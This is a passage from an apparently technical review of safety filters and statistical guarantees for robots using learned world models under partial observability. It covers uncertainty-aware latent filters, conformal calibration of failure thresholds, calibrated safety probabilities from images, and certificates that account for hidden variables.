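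A robot can also fail because it meets a situation its training data didn't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter for this case in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They train several networks to predict the next latent, each starting from different random weights. Training on the same data makes the networks agree in familiar situations, but they tend to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid, just like a spill.

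The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that every network assigns to the outcome, which Seo and colleagues attribute to randomness and partial observability. The remainder is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

A simplified version with two networks and the pan shows how the filter can fail to respond to a risk that both networks estimate correctly. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar pan, one network gives a 0.02 probability of overheating and the other gives 0.9. Their average is 0.46, which has an entropy of 0.995 bits, while their individual entropies average 0.305 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.69 bits, and the filter intervenes. With familiar pans and sensor B, both networks learn the correct probability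 of 0.1. The entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are both 0.469 bits, so the disagreement is zero and the filter does not intervene, although every pan has a 10% chance of being overheated.

For unfamiliar situations, the method helps. In a simulated task, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and the top block has to end up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested 1,000 starting positions:

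| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also avoids disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Also avoids high predicted noise instead | 64% | 25% | 11% |

They also tested it on a real Jenga tower, with 720 recorded runs for training, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the filter with the disagreement measure allowed fewer collapses than the one without it.

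The filter in the table's last row responds to the noise that the other one subtracts, but it can still miss hidden variables because it measures noise in the predicted *latent*. If the latent has no variable for temperature, its next value can be perfectly predictable while the temperature is unknown. The wax trials used the same kind of pan, hotplate and camera images as the training runs, so a measure of unfamiliarity would probably have flagged little, leaving temperature an unknown unknown.

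Even when the latent represents the hidden condition as uncertain, the safety value can make a risky action look safe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it averages over the uncertainty instead of considering the worst outcome. If the predicted score is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would allow the action despite a 10% chance of failure.

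### Two tasks from one group

No independent replication of the wax or rice experiments has turned up so far. Both come from the same group of researchers, and Nakamura and Bajcsy also co-wrote the papers on the bag, the Jenga tower and the constraints specified by pictures. The nearest evidence from elsewhere is *PIGDreamer* (2025), by a different Huang, which also gives a world model information during training that it doesn't have when deployed. It was safer and performed better on navigation tasks than other safe reinforcement learning methods. That result supports the general idea of extra supervision, but the tasks didn't involve hidden temperature or contents.

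Kim and colleagues point out that they chose settings in which they could control what the sensors revealed, and that it's harder to tell in more complex environments whether a latent is missing information. They could compute the information score only because an infrared camera had supplied the labels. An engineer who doesn't know that temperature matters wouldn't have those labels, and so couldn't compute the score and see that it was low.

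Both tasks also have a fallback, lifting the pan or not pouring, that is safe whatever the hidden condition is. But in the tiger problem, the safe door depends on where the tiger is, and a filter can't choose a door safely without that information. Neither experiment tests a filter in a situation like that.

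## Statistical guarantees when the predicate stays uncertain

When the history leaves φ undetermined, no procedure can make every decision correctly, but designers can still bound the system's future error rate by running it many times and counting its errors. The bound's usefulness depends on which runs it averages over.

### Calibrating a failure threshold

In the rice task, Kim and colleagues set the cutoff for the predicted failure probability by *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a bound on future ones without assuming any particular probability distribution:

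1. Collect n runs that ended in a spill.
2. In each run, take the action sequence that caused the spill and record p, the highest failure probability that the world model predicted for it. The score is s = 1 − p, so a high score means that the model missed the danger.
3. Choose α, the tolerated share of missed spills. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
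4. Carry out a new action sequence only if its predicted failure probability is below ε = 1 − q.

Kim and colleagues used n = 50 and α = 0.12. The product 51 × 0.88 = 44.88 rounds up to 45, so q is the 45th smallest score and ε is the sixth-lowest failure probability among the 50 spills.

Now take a new action that would cause a spill. The robot accepts it only if its predicted probability is among the six lowest of all 51. If the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance of this is at most 6/51, or 11.8%. Therefore

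**Pr(action accepted | action would cause a spill) ≤ α**

The argument does not depend on the quality of the world model, which affects only the cutoff. The cutoff was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only robot had to refuse any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more.

The bound limits only the share of unsafe actions that the robot accepts, so it holds even for a useless sensor. Suppose a classifier for the pan with sensor B outputs 0.1 plus a little random noise. After calibration, the robot lifts about 12% of the overheated pans, as guaranteed, and about 12% of the others. The guarantee does not limit the share of lifted pans that are overheated, which stays at 10%, the same as among all pans.

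The guarantee also requires unsafe runs for calibration, at least 1/α − 1 of them for a limit of α. That is 99 spills for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer, the robot has to refuse everything. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo (2021) designed a warning system with the same type of guarantee and stressed that collecting data on unsafe situations can be very expensive.

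The 12% is an average over both calibration sets and new runs. An unlucky set of 50 spills makes the cutoff too lenient, and the robot's true false acceptance rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 20%. Setting the cutoff at the third-lowest probability instead of the sixth-lowest would keep the true rate below 12% with about 95% confidence. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods with this stricter kind of guarantee, but notes that they still average over new cases.

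Exchangeability fails if the kitchen switches to narrower bottles after calibration. It can also fail because of the filter itself, if the robot carries on after an intervention and reaches situations that never arose in the calibration runs. (Kim and colleagues avoided this by ending each run at the first intervention.)

### A group in which every run fails

Suppose 10% of the runs that end in a spill involve a cracked bottle, and that neither the camera nor the touch sensor detects the crack. The model gives these spills a probability of about 0.01 and all other spills a probability between 0.3 and 0.9.

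Among 50 calibration runs, we would expect five with cracked bottles, and these have the five lowest probabilities. The cutoff is the sixth lowest, which is above all of them, so the robot accepts every spill-causing action with a cracked bottle. With a sound bottle, it accepts a spill-causing action only if the action's probability is lower than those of all 45 sound bottles in the calibration set, and the chance of that is 1 in 46. The overall rate of accepting spill-causing actions is 0.1 + 0.9/46, or just under 12%. The bound holds even though the filter never stops a spill from a cracked bottle.

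A stricter overall limit would protect this group. If a group makes up a share δ of the cases and the error rate within it is r, the overall error rate is at least δr. Keeping the overall rate below αδ therefore keeps the rate below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* for groups defined by the observed input. The inequality also holds for groups defined by a hidden variable, so it covers the cracked bottles even if nobody knows which ones they are.

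Limiting false acceptances to 12% in every 10% group requires an overall limit of 1.2%, which takes at least 83 spills to calibrate. With 83 spills, the cutoff would be the lowest probability among them, about 0.01, so the robot would hardly ever pour.

If cracked bottles made a distinctive sound when gripped, designers could set a separate cutoff for cracked bottles. A latent that discarded the sound would prevent this, but an encoder that kept the sound would fix the problem. If no observation reveals the crack, the robot can't determine which cutoff to apply.

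### No assumption-free guarantee for a single history

One could ask for a guarantee that holds after each individual history instead of on average. Barber and colleagues explain the difference with a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's response to a drug. The ranges may be right for 95% of all patients and yet wrong for every patient under 25. In symbols, where C(X) is the predicted range for a patient with characteristics X and Y is the outcome:

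- Average guarantee: Pr(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α
- Individual guarantee: Pr(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

Conformal prediction provides the average guarantee for every distribution of the data. According to Barber and colleagues, Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method provides the individual guarantee for every distribution. Any method that did would have to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every x, except at single values of x that have positive probability.

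This is because a finite data set almost never contains the exact input in question. No two camera recordings are identical, so the calibration runs can't rule out that this recording always precedes a spill. A filter that must accept at most 12% of unsafe actions after every history therefore has to treat almost every history as possibly unsafe. After each of those histories, it can accept at most 12% of actions, including safe ones.

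The exception for recurring inputs applies to the pan, because one reading from sensor A gives only two possible histories, "hot" and "cold". Anyone with enough labeled pans can count how many were overheated after each.

For inputs that don't recur, Barber and colleagues consider a compromise that requires the guarantee to hold for every group above a certain size. Their main theorem shows that, measured by the expected length of the ranges, no method does essentially better than limiting the overall error rate to αδ. A guarantee for a restricted set of groups, such as patients similar to the present one, is possible, but it becomes harder to achieve as the set becomes more complex.

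Making assumptions is another way to avoid the impossibility. If similar inputs have similar outcomes, estimates for each input can become accurate as the amount of data grows. The belief state also gives a probability for each history, because it is computed from transition and observation probabilities that are assumed to be known.

### Calibrated safety chances from images

A monitor can report the probability that the system will be safe instead of accepting or rejecting an action. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) asked how likely a racing car is to stay on the track for the next few seconds, given an image. They found it easier to predict well-calibrated probabilities than "safe" or "unsafe" labels over longer horizons. This makes sense under partial observability, since the images may determine the probability without determining the label.

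Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, extended the work to better world models and a physical car. Predictions are calibrated if, among all cases given a 90% chance of safety, about 90% turn out safe. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. To reduce it, they adjusted each network's outputs on held-out data. The calibration errors below are for a convolutional network at the longest horizon tested, and the last two columns come from a separate test 18 frames ahead:

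| System | Safe if | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Average error bound | Errors within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (simulated) | On the track | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 96.2% |
| Cart pole (simulated) | Pole within 6° of upright | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 96.1% |
| Donkey car (physical) | In the right lane | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 98.5% |

Some of the error before calibration may come from training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, whatever their true proportions.

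A well-calibrated monitor may still fail to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. At the same horizon, the racing-car network with a calibration error of 0.009 labelled 54% of the unsafe cases "safe".

The error bounds come from a form of conformal prediction. Mao and colleagues sort the predictions into bins of equal size. From each bin, they repeatedly draw N cases at random and record the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that were safe. The bin's bound is a value that about 95% of these gaps don't exceed.

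Their theorem covers only the average over another N cases from the same bin, although they describe the resulting interval as containing the true probability of safety in 95% of cases. The bound depends on N. If every prediction in a bin is 0.9 and 10% of its cases are unsafe, the bound is about 0.06 for N = 100 and 0.9 for N = 1, even though the individual probabilities are the same.

Such an average can also hide compression loss. A monitor that always predicts a 90% chance that the pan is safe to lift is perfectly calibrated whether its latent discarded sensor A's reading or it had only sensor B, so a calibration test on its outputs gives the same result in both cases.

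Mao and colleagues limit their method to systems whose safety can be inferred from raw sensor data, and give an aircraft under internal stress as an example outside its scope. Their way of handling the distorted images that world models predict depends particularly on this limit. It adjusts the safety classifier until its outputs are confident and consistent across altered copies of an image. On distorted racing-car images, this reduced the share of unsafe cases classified as safe from 53% to 7%. For the pan with sensor B, however, the correct output is an uncertain 0.1, so pushing the classifier towards certainty would make it worse.

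### Why logged data can mislead

Calibration data often come from logs of human operators, who may see things that the machine's sensors don't. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, show with a small example how badly this can go wrong. In driving terms, a road is icy half the time. Speeding up is safe with probability 1 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, while holding speed is safe with probability 0.9 on a dry road and 1 on ice. The driver sees the ice and never speeds up on it. On a dry road, the driver speeds up half the time. The logs record the actions and outcomes but not the ice:

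| Action | Safe in the logs | Safe if a controller that can't see ice chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 100% | 55% |
| Hold speed | 97% | 95% |

In the logs, speeding up looks like the safer action because the driver did it only when it was safe. Longer logs would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. Conformal calibration on these logs would also fail, because runs with the driver and runs with the controller aren't exchangeable.

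### A certificate for long-term risk

Jing and Nakahira's controller keeps track of Ψ(x, t), the probability of staying safe from time t to the end of the run, given the visible state x and assuming that a fixed reference policy takes over at t. It allows an action only if the expected value of Ψ doesn't fall:

E[Ψ(Xₜ₊₁, t + 1) | Xₜ, Uₜ] ≥ Ψ(Xₜ, t)

Here Xₜ is the visible state and Uₜ is the action. Suppose Ψ is now 0.90. If an action leads to 0.95 or 0.80 with equal probability, the expected value of Ψ is 0.875, so the controller forbids it. If an action leads to 0.97 or 0.85 with equal probability, the expected value is 0.91, so the controller allows it.

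If Ψ starts above 1 − ε and its expected value never falls, the expected value is still above 1 − ε at the end of the run. By then nothing is left to predict, so Ψ is either 1 or 0. The proof freezes the state at the first violation, so the final state records whether a violation occurred, as the failure flag does in the depot example. The final expected value is therefore the probability that the whole run was safe, and a condition applied at each step keeps the risk of a violation over the whole run below ε.

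At least one action always meets the condition, because the condition is equivalent to requiring that an action be at least as safe as the reference policy's choices are on average, and the safest action can't be less safe than that average. But the reference policy must already be safe with probability above 1 − ε from the starting state, and the certificate doesn't provide such a policy.

To apply the condition, the controller needs the probabilities for its own actions, not those in the logs. Jing and Nakahira obtain them from a *mediator*, an observed variable through which the action has all of its effect. The formula, known as the front-door adjustment, uses only quantities from the logs:

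Pr(x′ | x, u) = Σₘ Pr(m | x, u) Σᵤ′ Pr(x′ | x, u′, m) Pr(u′ | x)

The left-hand side is the probability of the next visible state x′ if the controller chooses action u. On the right, m is the mediator and u′ runs over the actions in the logs.

Suppose the logs also record what the car did, and a faulty pedal occasionally makes it speed up when the driver wanted to hold speed, regardless of ice. Speeding up was always safe when the driver wanted to, but only 40% of the time when the driver wanted to hold speed, because the road was often icy. The driver wanted to speed up 25% of the time and to hold speed the other 75%, so the inner sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is the correct figure. Without the faults, which act as a small experiment, the logs would contain no case of the car speeding up on ice, and the formula couldn't be applied.

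The hidden variable must not influence the mediator directly, so the method would fail if ice affected the pedal. Other causal inference techniques can replace the mediator, but they have their own requirements for what must be observed.

The method makes two assumptions, whichever technique supplies the probabilities. First, safety must depend only on the visible state, so the method addresses prediction gaps but not estimation gaps. Second, given the current visible state, the hidden variable must be independent of everything that happened before. Ice that varies from place to place can meet this condition, but a pan that stays overheated or a cable that stays worn can't.

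Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car with a varying speed limit. The road's slipperiness is hidden and weakens the car's acceleration and braking. The driver in the logged data brakes harder when the road is slippery. Over runs of 10 steps with ε = 0.2, their controller met the safety objective. A control barrier function based on the logged statistics did not, even though its actions satisfied its own safety condition.

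However, their controller received unbiased values for the safety of each action instead of estimating them from the logs. The simulation therefore supports the certificate when the probabilities are correct, but doesn't show how well it would work with estimated ones. The controllers also used different safety conditions and different data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

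### From the latent to the physical state

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, aim for a guarantee about the hidden physical state itself. Their controller, published in February 2026, updates its latent model while it runs. An encoder q gives a distribution over latents z for the history h, a decoder p(x | z) turns each latent into a distribution over physical states x, and together they give

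p(x | h) = ∫ p(x | z) q(z | h) dz

The safety requirement is that x meet its constraints with probability at least 1 − δ under this distribution. This guarantee depends on the decoder being right, but the paper assumes a decoder exists without saying how to learn or check it. The updates adjust the model to make the latest observation more likely and never use a measured physical state. As with the two groups of pans in the factory, observations alone can't show which latent means "overheated".

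A lemma in the safety proof shows that if the predicted latent meets the constraints with enough margin, the actual latent meets them with probability at least 1 − δ. A corollary then states the same for the physical state, without allowing for decoder errors. The lemma's margin is also only one standard deviation of prediction error, which gives a probability of 84% for a single Gaussian variable and a linear constraint. A 95% guarantee would take 1.64 standard deviations.

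During operation, the controller widens its margin when observations differ from its predictions. This helps if the dynamics change in a way the sensors can detect, but an uninformative sensor such as B never produces an unexpected observation that would reveal a wrong decoder.

In the simulations, the sensors measured both state variables directly, with little noise, so the decoder had almost nothing to infer. The controller stayed within its limits when the dynamics changed abruptly or gradually and when the sensors slowly drifted. None of these tests included a safety variable that the sensors didn't measure.

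One could fix the argument by measuring physical states, estimating how often they violate a constraint that the latent appears to meet, and adding that rate to δ, as in the earlier bound for latent models. The resulting guarantee would again hold on average over runs, not for each history.

### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold (Kim and colleagues) | Share of unsafe actions accepted, averaged over runs and calibration sets | Calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable |
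| Calibrated chances (Mao and colleagues) | Average error within a bin of similar predictions | New cases resemble the validation data |
| Probability certificate (Jing and Nakahira) | Risk over a whole run, given the visible starting state | Correct action probabilities, and a hidden variable without memory |
| Predictive distribution (Nuchkrua and Boonto) | Risk at each step, given the history | Correct decoder |

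Someone about to lift a particular pan needs to know the risk given that pan's history. Only the predictive distribution is meant to provide this, and it depends on a decoder that observations alone can't confirm.
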